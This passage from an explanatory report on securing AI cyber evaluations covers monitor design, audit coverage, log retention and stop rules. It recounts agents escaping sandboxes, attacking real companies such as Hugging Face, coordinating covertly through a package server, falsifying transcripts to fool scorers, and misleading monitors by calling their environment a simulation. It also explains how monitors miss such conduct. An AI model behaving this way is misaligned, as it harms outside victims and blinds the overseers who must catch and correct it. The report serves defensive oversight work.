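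Larkfield sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report with no exceptions. The report covers its customer website and staff laptops, but not its ranges. It also lists "setting network access for each engagement" among the customer's duties, while the developer's draft contract gives that duty to Larkfield. With an afternoon's reading, the developer has found the same kind of gap that existed between Anthropic and Irregular.

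An engineer from the developer then tests a finished range from the inside. The range can't reach the public internet, but it can reach the cloud company's storage service, where any customer can upload files. Larkfield had approved this connection so that its machines could load their software. Larkfield replaces the connection with a local copy of the software, and the engineer repeats the test.

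Larkfield keeps its logs for 30 days and promises to report incidents within 72 hours. A former employee still has a working login. The firm agrees to keep logs for 12 months, to report any traffic that leaves a range within two hours, and to give each employee a personal login that expires with the project. It refuses to share transcripts, because other developers pay for the same scenarios. The developer accepts live network logs instead, and will get transcripts only after an incident. It pays for the nine working days the changes require.

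The two companies attach this division of duties to the contract, with a named person for each line:

| Duty | Responsible | Proof | If the proof is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the test needs the internet | Developer's security lead | Signed setup sheet | Larkfield does not build the range |
| Close the network | Larkfield's range engineer | Settings that match the sheet | The developer does not begin its test |
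| Test that the network is closed | Developer's engineer | Script results and firewall log | The developer withholds the API key |
| Compare the prompt with the setup sheet | Larkfield's test lead | Signed copy of both | The developer withholds the API key |
| Watch the runs | Larkfield's duty officer | A practice alarm on every shift | The developer suspends the API key |
| Warn other clients about a shared fault | Larkfield's chief executive | Written notice within one day, without client names | The developer may end the contract |
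| Close accounts and preserve logs at the end | Developer's access manager for accounts; Larkfield's range engineer for logs | List of closed accounts; test retrieval of an old log | The developer holds back the last payment |

The developer approves Larkfield for this model and this range. In the third week, Larkfield asks to move 500 runs to a cheaper cloud company. The developer treats that company as a new subcontractor and withholds the API key for those runs until its engineer has tested a range on the new machines.

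## Should monitors judge single actions or whole trajectories?

Larkfield's contract names a duty officer to watch the runs, but nobody can read 2,000 runs as they happen, so software has to screen them first and pick out what a person should see. The developer must decide whether that software judges single actions, whole runs, or many runs together. The evidence from 2026 favors combining all three, although most of it comes from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran after their own incidents.

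### What each level can see

In action-level approval, a person, a fixed rule or another model allows or blocks each proposed action. Trajectory monitoring judges an action in light of everything the agent has done so far. Cross-run monitoring compares the records of many agents to find contacts and patterns that no single record contains.

An action-level reviewer looks at an agent's proposed action and the rules of the task. A trajectory monitor looks at that action, all the agent's earlier actions and their results, and often the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before and between its actions). A cross-run monitor looks at these sequences from many agents, along with the logs of the services they share.

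Suppose two agents are working on separate tasks and must not communicate, but they use the same package server. Four ordinary steps are enough to break that rule:

| Step | The action alone | The action within its run | Both runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A installs a package | Permitted | The task needs it | Nothing unusual |
| Agent A writes a small file to the server's shared cache | Permitted, because installing software also writes to the cache | Looks like a note to itself | No package needs this file, and other runs can read it |
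| Agent B installs another package | Permitted | The task needs it | Nothing unusual |
| Agent B reads agent A's file | Permitted, because installing software also reads the cache | Looks like a search for software | Information has passed between isolated runs |

A trajectory monitor that clears both agents may be right about them. OpenAI found that agents in training often left their first notes on shared systems as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Other agents came across the notes and inferred that they were sharing the system. Agent A may not have intended to contact anyone, in which case its reasoning would contain no such intent for the monitor to detect.

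A single agent's record can mislead a monitor, as an exchange during the attack on Hugging Face shows. One agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, and it paused. According to OpenAI, another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. The first agent's record alone appears to show an agent stopping, receiving permission and continuing, as a careful agent should. A monitor needs both agents' records to tell that the permission came from an agent with no authority to give it.

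Cross-run monitoring is useful even when agents don't cooperate. Anthropic found no coordination in its incidents, but four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. In at least one of those runs, the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. That company would have been near the top of a list of outside addresses contacted by multiple runs. At AISI, later agents used GitHub accounts that an earlier agent had set up, and a similar list would have shown several runs logging in under the same names.

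Some changes are visible only across many trajectories. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A reviewer who read one trajectory at a time could have judged each one correctly and still missed the rise.

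### Approving actions by hand

The simplest action-level control is a person who approves each step. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI's agents took many of their actions without one. The size of the attack shows how much work approval would have been. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13. At 30 seconds each, that comes to

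17,613 × 30 seconds = 528,390 seconds, or about 147 hours.

The first and last recovered actions were about 108 hours apart, according to the times in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. If the agents had not waited for approval, one person working without sleep and spending about 30 seconds on each action would have finished some 39 hours after the attack ended. The load was also uneven. On July 11, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions. Approving them would have taken 64 hours, a full day's work for eight people on eight-hour shifts without breaks.

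These figures cover only what Hugging Face could recover. The agents also posted more than 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's package server, which would have taken at least another 583 hours to approve. Even in a normal evaluation, one pass through ExploitGym involves roughly 337,000 model calls. If each call led to an action, approving them all would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

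More approvers would not solve the problem, because they would have learned little from most of the actions. Hugging Face said that most attempts failed but that together they steadily opened a path for the agent (Fortune, 2026). An approver would have seen thousands of errors, with no way to know which variation was about to work. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* (Cardiet, 2026), a security company's blog post, describes the attack as a chain of familiar techniques. Few of those techniques would have stood out to an approver with half a minute for each.

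Approvers could instead judge groups of related actions. Hugging Face sorted its 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would take 52 hours to review at 30 seconds each. But a cluster takes longer to understand than a single command, and Hugging Face could form the clusters only after it had the whole record.

People can still approve a few important actions if software selects which ones. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, the auto-review feature has a second model check tool calls that need elevated permissions and either block risky ones or ask the user to confirm them. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar auto mode, in which a classifier checks every proposed action that no explicit rule already allows. The agent sees the reason for each refusal and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, the user has to decide.

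The rule about three refusals makes a control that otherwise judges single actions also depend on earlier ones, and Hugging Face's experience suggests why that helps. Dubach reports that the company's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained one object containing 136 keys. Each refusal was correct, and a monitor that counted them could have raised an alarm after the first few, however harmless the next request looked.

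### What the companies' own tests found

After their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic ran several monitors over the recorded transcripts to see which would have caught the behavior. The Anthropic results in the table cover its first three incidents.

| Monitor | What it judges | When it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's auto-review | Single actions that need elevated permissions | Before the action | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested; a preliminary result |
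| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor | Reasoning, actions and sequences of activity | Alerts staff when it finds something | Would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach |
| Anthropic's live blocking monitors | Attempts to escape, and unexpected internet access | Before the action | Caught the behavior "reliably" |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Single actions | Before the action | Would have refused 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the internal research model's |
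| Anthropic's offline monitor | Transcripts, including the reasoning | Afterwards | Would have flagged the Opus 4.7 and internal model incidents but probably missed Mythos 5 |

The results don't show that trajectory monitoring is always better. Auto mode, an action-level control, would probably have stopped the Mythos 5 attack, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of its incidents. The offline monitor had the whole transcript but flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claim that its environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the same monitor flagged about 50 percent. The monitor therefore failed because it relied on the model's reasoning, not because it saw too much of the run.

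The internal research model produced the opposite result. The offline monitor flagged that incident because the model wrote about the harm it was causing. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident without those statements, perhaps because the actions alone did not make the harm clear. Auto mode also did badly in this case. Its instructions tell it not to block the intended work of a hacking exercise, and this run looked unusually similar to a normal one.

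Anthropic also tested the cyber classifiers that protect its released models. They would have blocked all three incidents, but only by stopping the evaluations themselves. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described an exercise in attacking computers. Even when the classifiers scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript, many of them from before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in cyber evaluations because both flag too much.

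The same concern applies to the better results. A high catch rate is useful only if the false alarm rate is tolerable, and OpenAI's account of the auto-review test doesn't report how much legitimate hacking the reviewer would have stopped. ExploitGym tasks require agents to break into software, so the amount could be large.

These tests also benefit from hindsight. Anthropic built its live blocking monitors after the incidents to detect this kind of behavior, and OpenAI used its investigation's findings to make its monitor better at recognizing what the agents had done. By contrast, Anthropic had not built auto mode for this kind of failure, and it had designed its offline monitor mainly to catch sabotage, though also unusually reckless actions like these. Each of these two failed on one incident out of three. Their results are probably the better guide to how a monitor will perform on an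 incident its designers haven't seen.

A replay also can't show how an agent would have responded to the monitor. Anthropic tested this in a limited way by letting the models continue from the point of a refusal. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was refused again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and returned to reconnaissance, while the internal research model rarely tried to continue its attack. One early refusal might have been enough to stop that model's attack, but Anthropic doesn't rely on this because only 7 percent of the model's actions were refused.

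OpenAI's claim of more than a day's warning is plausible, since agents set up their new message board on July 8 and first obtained Hugging Face's production credentials early on July 11. In July, OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors covering many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations.

### Acting early or knowing more

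A monitor that judges single actions can block one before it does harm, but may lack the context to recognize that it is harmful. A monitor that judges whole trajectories has that context but may respond too late. LLMBase, a site that summarizes AI news, reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. That is quick enough to find a pattern of bad behavior, but not to prevent an attack during the session.

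The most aggressive Opus 4.7 run shows how little time a person can have to respond to an alert. For about the first 1,800 of its 2,074 actions, the model attacked its assigned target without finding the flag. It began attacking the real company at action 1,816, started downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841 and deleted a user account at about action 1,911. Anthropic's affected runs had between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so at an average pace the 25 actions between the start of the attack and the download took roughly 7 to 25 minutes. Someone alerted at action 1,816 would have had to open the alert, understand it and stop the run within that time to prevent the download.

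Nothing in a single command at that point settled whether the website belonged to the exercise. The history was more informative, because the agent had spent 1,800 actions on one machine and then switched to a public address. A trajectory monitor that ran live could have used this, but constant rereading is expensive. If a monitor reads the entire record before each of n actions, it reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

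actions in total, compared with n if it reads each action once. For this run, the total is more than 1,000 times as large. A monitor that rereads the record after every 50th action needs only about 21 times as much reading. Its check at action 1,850 would have come in the middle of the download and well before the deletion. Engineers can lower the cost further by giving the monitor a summary of the earlier steps, but the summary may omit the detail that matters.

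Action-level monitors have a different problem, because even a small error rate makes a false alarm likely over a long run. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run of 2,074 actions, if its errors are independent. If every flag ended the run, testers would lose most of their long runs, including the ones that best measure what a model can do. To keep the loss below 5 percent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 40,000. A monitor that gives a single verdict on the whole run could wrongly flag one clean run in 20 for the same loss.

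For most flags, then, it makes sense to refuse the action and let the run continue, as auto mode does. Ending a run over a single action is reasonable when that action could not be a legitimate part of the test. Anthropic says that when its new classifier detects aggressive probing of the sandbox, an attempt to escape it, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

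Monitoring a whole run can also reveal trouble before the agent has done anything wrong. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognized that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a harness fault made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. None of those attempts was dangerous, so a reviewer judging single actions would have had no reason to object. A monitor that recognized the first failed attempt as a sign of a broken task could have ended the run before the agent went looking for other machines.

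### How far to trust written reasoning

Monitors read the chain of thought because it may contain a plan before the agent carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why it should often do so. Complex planning needs working memory for intermediate results. In Transformers, which nearly all leading models use, a sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text the model writes. For such tasks, the text is part of how the model works out what to do.

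OpenAI's agents fit this description well. They wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the program that would grade them, which helps explain why a monitor reading it would have given early warning. But the argument applies only to reasoning too long for a model to do without writing it down, and Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

The Mythos 5 incident involved a different weakness, because the model wrote plenty of reasoning but the reasoning was biased. When Anthropic's researchers later asked it about possible harm, it was more willing to admit harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. A monitor should therefore check an agent's explanation against its actions, particularly when the agent claims that its environment isn't real.

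Developers can also make the chain of thought less reliable by rewarding or punishing what a model writes there during training, since the model may learn to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but before its freeze in April it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. When it later adapted its live classifier for training environments, it changed the design so that the model would have no incentive to evade the classifier.

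Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because noticing a problem in one trajectory is different from raising useful alerts across millions. Fortune (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the outside investigation. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher who took part, said the AI agents used to analyze the transcripts often missed key details or made mistakes.

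Greenblatt's observation is weaker evidence against monitoring than it may seem. The investigators' AI agents had to explain a campaign that ran across more than a thousand very long transcripts. A monitor only has to detect that something is wrong in one of them, and the agents that discussed attacking Hugging Face did so openly. Küsters's point about scale is harder to answer. If a developer launches 20,000 runs and a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff receive 200 false alarms and may overlook the real one.

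The transcript may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Even so, a monitor should compare the transcript with records that the agent can't reach, such as the network log of a firewall outside the sandbox. If the firewall logged a thousand requests during an hour when the transcript shows little activity, the reviewer can tell that something is wrong without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

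### Combining the levels

The checks that need the least compute should run first. A fixed rule can refuse any connection to an address outside the test without calling a model, so it is practical to apply to every action. A fast reviewer can then concentrate on actions that change permissions, write to shared storage or contact something new. The reviewer needs the scope of the exercise and a short history of the run because an attack can look like the assigned work, as auto mode's result for the internal research model shows.

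A trajectory monitor can lag behind the agent and review the run as a whole. Anthropic's results suggest using two versions, one that sees the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't, and raising an alarm if either finds a problem. The version without the reasoning would have caught Mythos 5, and the version with it would have caught the internal research model. Using both versions produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs and their errors are independent, together they flag about 2 percent.

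Cross-run monitoring can begin with simple counts that show which files one run wrote and another read, which outside addresses several runs have contacted, and whether traffic to a shared service has suddenly grown. Within a few hours of the first message on OpenAI's main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. The agents sent these messages by creating new folders on the package server, so a count of new folders per hour would have revealed the activity without anyone reading the messages. Having models read everything is much more expensive, and METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in API credits. It makes sense to reserve close reading for runs with unusual counts.

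Judging a whole trajectory requires records that can be combined. Dubach recommends recording model actions, tool calls, identity events and network events on one clock. Without one, an investigator may be unable to tell whether agent A wrote a file before agent B read it. Each record also needs to identify the run it came from, which a shared login makes difficult. When a supplier hosts the test, the developer may hold the model's outputs while the supplier holds the network logs, so they have to agree which of them will compare the records during the runs.

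Hugging Face's defense offers some evidence that linking scattered activity works. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions spread across numerous short-lived sandboxes, and Cardiet writes that the company detected and reconstructed the attack largely with AI. As the victim, Hugging Face did this without access to the agents' reasoning or instructions. A developer has access to both, so it should be able to connect the actions earlier.

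OpenAI is moving toward a combined system, in which chain-of-thought monitors look at sequences of activity as well as single steps. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. Separately, OpenAI is setting a common standard for monitoring accounts, networks and the systems that control its machines.

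In the example of the two agents, a combined system's fast reviewer would flag the file agent A wrote, because no package needs it. The trajectory monitor would find an innocent explanation and let the run continue. When agent B requested the file, the server would hold the request until the cross-run monitor had checked it, because the file came from another run. This check would happen before any information passed between the agents, whereas a review of the finished transcripts would come too late. However, the check depends on the server labeling every file correctly, and an agent that took over the server could change the labels, so giving each agent a private package server is still safer.

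## How much evaluation activity must be logged and reviewed?

Even a good monitor can't catch an event that never reaches it. Audit coverage is the share of evaluation activity that a developer records, reviews, and reviews well enough to reveal a problem. For a single event, such as an agent logging in to an outside company's server, it is the product of three probabilities:

coverage = P(a log records the event) × P(someone reviews the record) × P(the reviewer recognizes the problem)

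Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. The reviewer can be a person or a model.

Suppose a supplier's logs capture 95 percent of such events, its staff review 20 percent of the runs, and they recognize 80 percent of the problems in the runs they review. Coverage is then

0.95 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.152, or about 15 percent.

Perfect logs would raise this only to 16 percent, and reviewers who never missed anything to 19 percent, but reviewing every run would raise it to 76 percent. This supplier should therefore review more runs before it spends money on better reviewers.

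The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off the filters' blocking on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors chatted with Anthropic's models. The setting also turned off logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and finding the messages later required going back to the raw transcripts. These chats were not evaluations, but evaluators routinely turn safeguards off and should check that doing so leaves logging on.

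OpenAI had trouble recognizing the importance of what its staff saw. It reports that around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. But in early July, the leaders of the company's incident response still did not understand why the board mattered.

### Anthropic's search for incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its cyber evaluations and stopped all of them on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the attacks, so a developer can't count on victims to report what its own review misses.

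The July search was fast partly because it did not check every file. Anthropic says it used an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. A better reviewer would not have found this incident in July, because the search did not cover those transcripts.

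Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial filter selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million selected transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

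Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that detected only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47^4). Anthropic also knew by then what these incidents looked like. A first stage that looks for internet access is poorly suited to finding agents that contact each other through an internal server, as OpenAI's did.

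The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the scan as something almost no other developer could carry out, and notes that it still took until August to find an incident from January. The first point is probably right, but the delay had less to do with the size of the search than with Anthropic's lack of a complete list of the runs that had internet access. If the supplier's firewall had labeled every outgoing connection with a run number, a simple program could have produced that list without reading any transcripts.

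### Why random samples miss rare incidents

Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first scan's results can be used to calculate how well random samples of different sizes would have worked.

That scan found six affected runs. Four attacked the same company, and the other two incidents involved one run each. If a reviewer picks a fraction f of all runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six is

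1 − (1 − f)^6.

To include all three incidents, the sample needs at least one of the four runs that attacked the same company and both of the single runs. The chance of that is

[1 − (1 − f)^4] × f × f.

| Share of runs in the sample | Chance of including any affected run | Chance of including a given single-run incident | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6 percent | 1 percent | 0.0004 percent |
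| 10 percent | 47 percent | 10 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 98 percent | 50 percent | 23 percent |
| 90 percent | Almost 100 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent |

A 10 percent sample here means reading about 14,100 transcripts, with a slightly better than even chance of including none of the affected runs. A 50 percent sample would almost certainly reveal that something was wrong, but would probably miss at least one of the three incidents, leaving Anthropic unable to warn that victim. For a 95 percent chance of including all three incidents, reviewers would need to read about 97.5 percent of the runs.

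These figures also assume that reviewers recognize every affected run they review. If they recognize 80 percent of them, the chance of finding at least one in a 10 percent sample falls from 47 to 39 percent.

Random samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If one run in 20 has a broken target, for example, a random sample of 100 will include at least one such run more than 99 percent of the time. A developer can therefore use samples to check task quality. To look for attacks on outsiders, it should screen every run and read those with warning signs. All six affected runs had contacted outside addresses, so a reviewer who started with runs that made such connections would have had far fewer transcripts to read.

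### Records beyond the transcript

A transcript covers the text exchanged between a model and its harness. An agent can start a program that keeps working after the agent has moved on, and the transcript may contain nothing about what that program does later. Other records fill such gaps:

| Record | What it adds | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | Every connection out of the sandbox, including those made by programs that an agent left running | Whoever runs the outer firewall |
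| Identity log | Which account or key opened which service, and any new accounts or rights | The developer, the cloud company or the provider of the API |
| Host log | Programs started and rights gained on the machine under the sandbox | Whoever runs that machine |
| Supplier log | Changes to the test range, and requests to package servers and other shared services | The supplier |
| Setup record | The prompt, model version, software versions and network settings of each run | The developer and the supplier |

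OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on July 19 after a cybersecurity tool flagged unusual identity-related activity connected with the package server. OpenAI then learned from outside records where the activity had led. On July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its own systems. While investigating that break-in, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Comparing these few names and keys was enough to link the two cases.

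People can also misuse an evaluator's keys. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. Requests that a thief sends from another computer appear in the API provider's usage records but not in the evaluator's own transcripts.

Matching records is harder when exact times are missing. OpenAI gave METR transcripts with approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. METR's investigators had to reconstruct those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

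METR also tested how complete its transcripts were. It drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the action that had posted each one. From this, it estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. A developer can run a similar test by choosing 100 random connections from its firewall log and looking for each in the transcripts. If ten are missing, the transcripts include about 90 percent of the logged connections.

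### How long to keep the logs

Logs have to be kept for longer than an incident can go undetected. OpenAI's investigation found that the first file an agent is known to have written to the package server dated from April 20. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 90 days, the record of that file would have disappeared on July 19, the day of the alert. At Anthropic, at least 182 days passed between the January incident and its discovery in August, so even a 180-day limit would have been too short.

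The one-year minimum for suppliers' logs is therefore also sensible for the developer's own transcripts and its network, identity and host logs. A year covers both delays and leaves some time to investigate. When a developer suspects an incident, it should pause all scheduled deletion, including at its suppliers. It can keep a short index of each run for several years at little cost, listing the model, date, supplier, network setting and outside addresses contacted. If a supplier later reports an old fault, the developer can use the index to find which runs it affected.

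Developers should also keep the model version for as long as they keep its logs. Anthropic's researchers could test their first explanation of the incidents only because they could rerun the same models from points in the old transcripts. A dangerous model can stay in encrypted storage that very few people can open.

Retention rules don't help if a record disappears within minutes. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's container had reset. The harness and the sandbox's host machine should therefore send each log entry to separate storage as soon as they create it.

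### Why agents must not be able to change the logs

OpenAI's agents had a reason to falsify their records because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, always with the stated aim of fooling the scorer. It found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to evade human reviewers. But tampering meant to fool a scorer can mislead human investigators just as badly if both rely on the same record.

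METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it evaluated, or about 7 percent. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, where they shared ways of tampering, so this rate doesn't represent evaluations in general. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed several known cases, and it can't rule out subtler changes.

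OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This statement and METR's apparently conflicting account, which is based on transcripts OpenAI supplied, can both be true. The graders and monitors may use a different record from the one METR received. OpenAI may also mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. METR found no successful change of that kind either, but an unaltered log can still contain false entries.

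The statements conflict if OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts as METR and OpenAI counts a false entry as an effect on the log. METR believes that a model checking the runs would probably have used transcripts like METR's, so this is a serious possibility. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation, so neither document establishes whether the statements conflict.

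Both accounts lead to the same two requirements for evaluation design. First, agents must not be able to change or delete stored entries. The entries should be stored outside the cluster where agents work, under an account that can add entries but not edit them. No machine in the cluster should hold the credentials for that storage. OpenAI copied the message board's contents on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but can't rule it out.

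To make later changes detectable, the logging system can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code, from each entry together with the code of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An intruder who controls the logging system could recompute all the codes, so the developer should regularly send the latest one to another organization, such as the supplier. The code reveals nothing useful about the entries, so sending it does not expose any private tests.

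Second, investigators need records from more than one source, because fingerprints can't detect an entry that was false from the start. These records should come from separate systems so that an agent that takes over one can't falsify them all.

### The price of full coverage

Having a capable model read everything closely would cost too much. METR's $400,000 in API credits comes to roughly $300 per transcript, though the total included analyzing the message board and repeating some of the work, and the transcripts were unusually long. At that rate, reviewing Anthropic's first 141,006 runs would cost about $42 million, and reviewing its 481 million transcripts about $144 billion.

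Anthropic's two-stage process avoided most of this cost because Claude had to review only about one transcript in 50. But an incident that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Reviewers should therefore send a random sample of rejected transcripts to the second stage to learn what kinds of problems the first one overlooks.

Human reviewers can read only a tiny part of what remains. If the second stage had wrongly passed them 1 percent of its 9.2 million transcripts, they would have had 92,000 false alarms. Checking these at ten minutes each to find seven affected runs would have taken about 15,300 hours, or nearly eight years for one full-time employee.

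Privacy is a stronger objection to letting people read every log than to recording it. Most evaluation transcripts contain invented companies and an agent's commands, but after an attack on a real company they may also contain that company's passwords and customer data. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the victims. Identity and host logs also record what the developer's own staff do. A developer can reduce these risks by encrypting the logs, screening them with software first, and recording who opens a transcript and why. Reviewers can work from copies with names and passwords removed, while the original stays sealed as evidence.

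Reviewers' mistakes are harder to fix. METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze the transcripts. One overlooked a lot of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the reviewed agent's point of view. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent did not clearly explain that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

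Adding more reviewers of the same kind would do little to correct a shared bias like this. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, and a person should read the original passages behind any important finding. Careful investigators still make errors. Anthropic corrected its September assessment a day after publishing it because the assessment said the internal research model had broken into several neighboring systems, when the model had gained access to only one.

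A developer can measure its coverage by planting harmless test events. For example, staff might use normal-looking runs to make 50 forbidden connections to a server they own, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers report 38 of them, coverage for that kind of event is about 76 percent. Coverage may be lower for other kinds of events, because staff can plant only those they have thought of. The automated tests that OpenAI is developing for its controls could include planted events.

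Coverage matters most when a search finds nothing, because it determines how strongly that result suggests there were no incidents. METR wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. With 15 percent coverage, as in the supplier example, a search would have about a 5 percent chance of finding nothing even if there had been 18 separate incidents. With 76 percent coverage, the chance would be about the same with only two incidents. An organization that reports a clean search should therefore say how many runs it searched, which records it used, and how many planted events its reviewers found.

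## When should an alarm stop an evaluation, and who decides?

OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking the rules more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the tests continued. A stop rule sets out in advance which observations halt an evaluation and who may halt it, so that staff don't have to debate whether to stop while the agents keep working.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

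Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report, because METR's investigators did not examine how the company responded.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or mention any decision that followed. During June, agents kept using the board and found more ways to misuse the package server.

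On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to see which services on a network respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason, but port sweeps are routine in hacking, so this one may have looked like assigned work. The agents had gained administrator rights the day before. OpenAI's first confirmed record of them using those rights to run their own commands is from June 29, so stopping the run on June 27 could have prevented most of the damage to the server.

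The server failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs of a full takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. But the incident response leaders did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

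Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI does not report searching its own logs for a connection at that point.

The next alarm came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems in those five and a half hours. They read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems. METR also found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, for reasons it does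 not know.

In August, OpenAI was drafting a list of behaviors that staff must escalate. The draft includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and circumventing a third party's security controls. The table applies a stop rule based on that list to OpenAI's own timeline.

| Date | Who knew what | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team knew of the message board and the forbidden internet access | Pause the runs involved and tell the incident leaders |
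| June 27 | Responders knew that ExploitGym agents were communicating and moving through the network | Stop every ExploitGym run that used the package server |
| July 5 | Responders knew of the takeover; their leaders did not know of the message board | Keep cyber evaluations stopped until the leaders had the June findings |
| July 7 | Staff had closed the known flaws | Refuse the restart, because nobody had dealt with the contact between agents |
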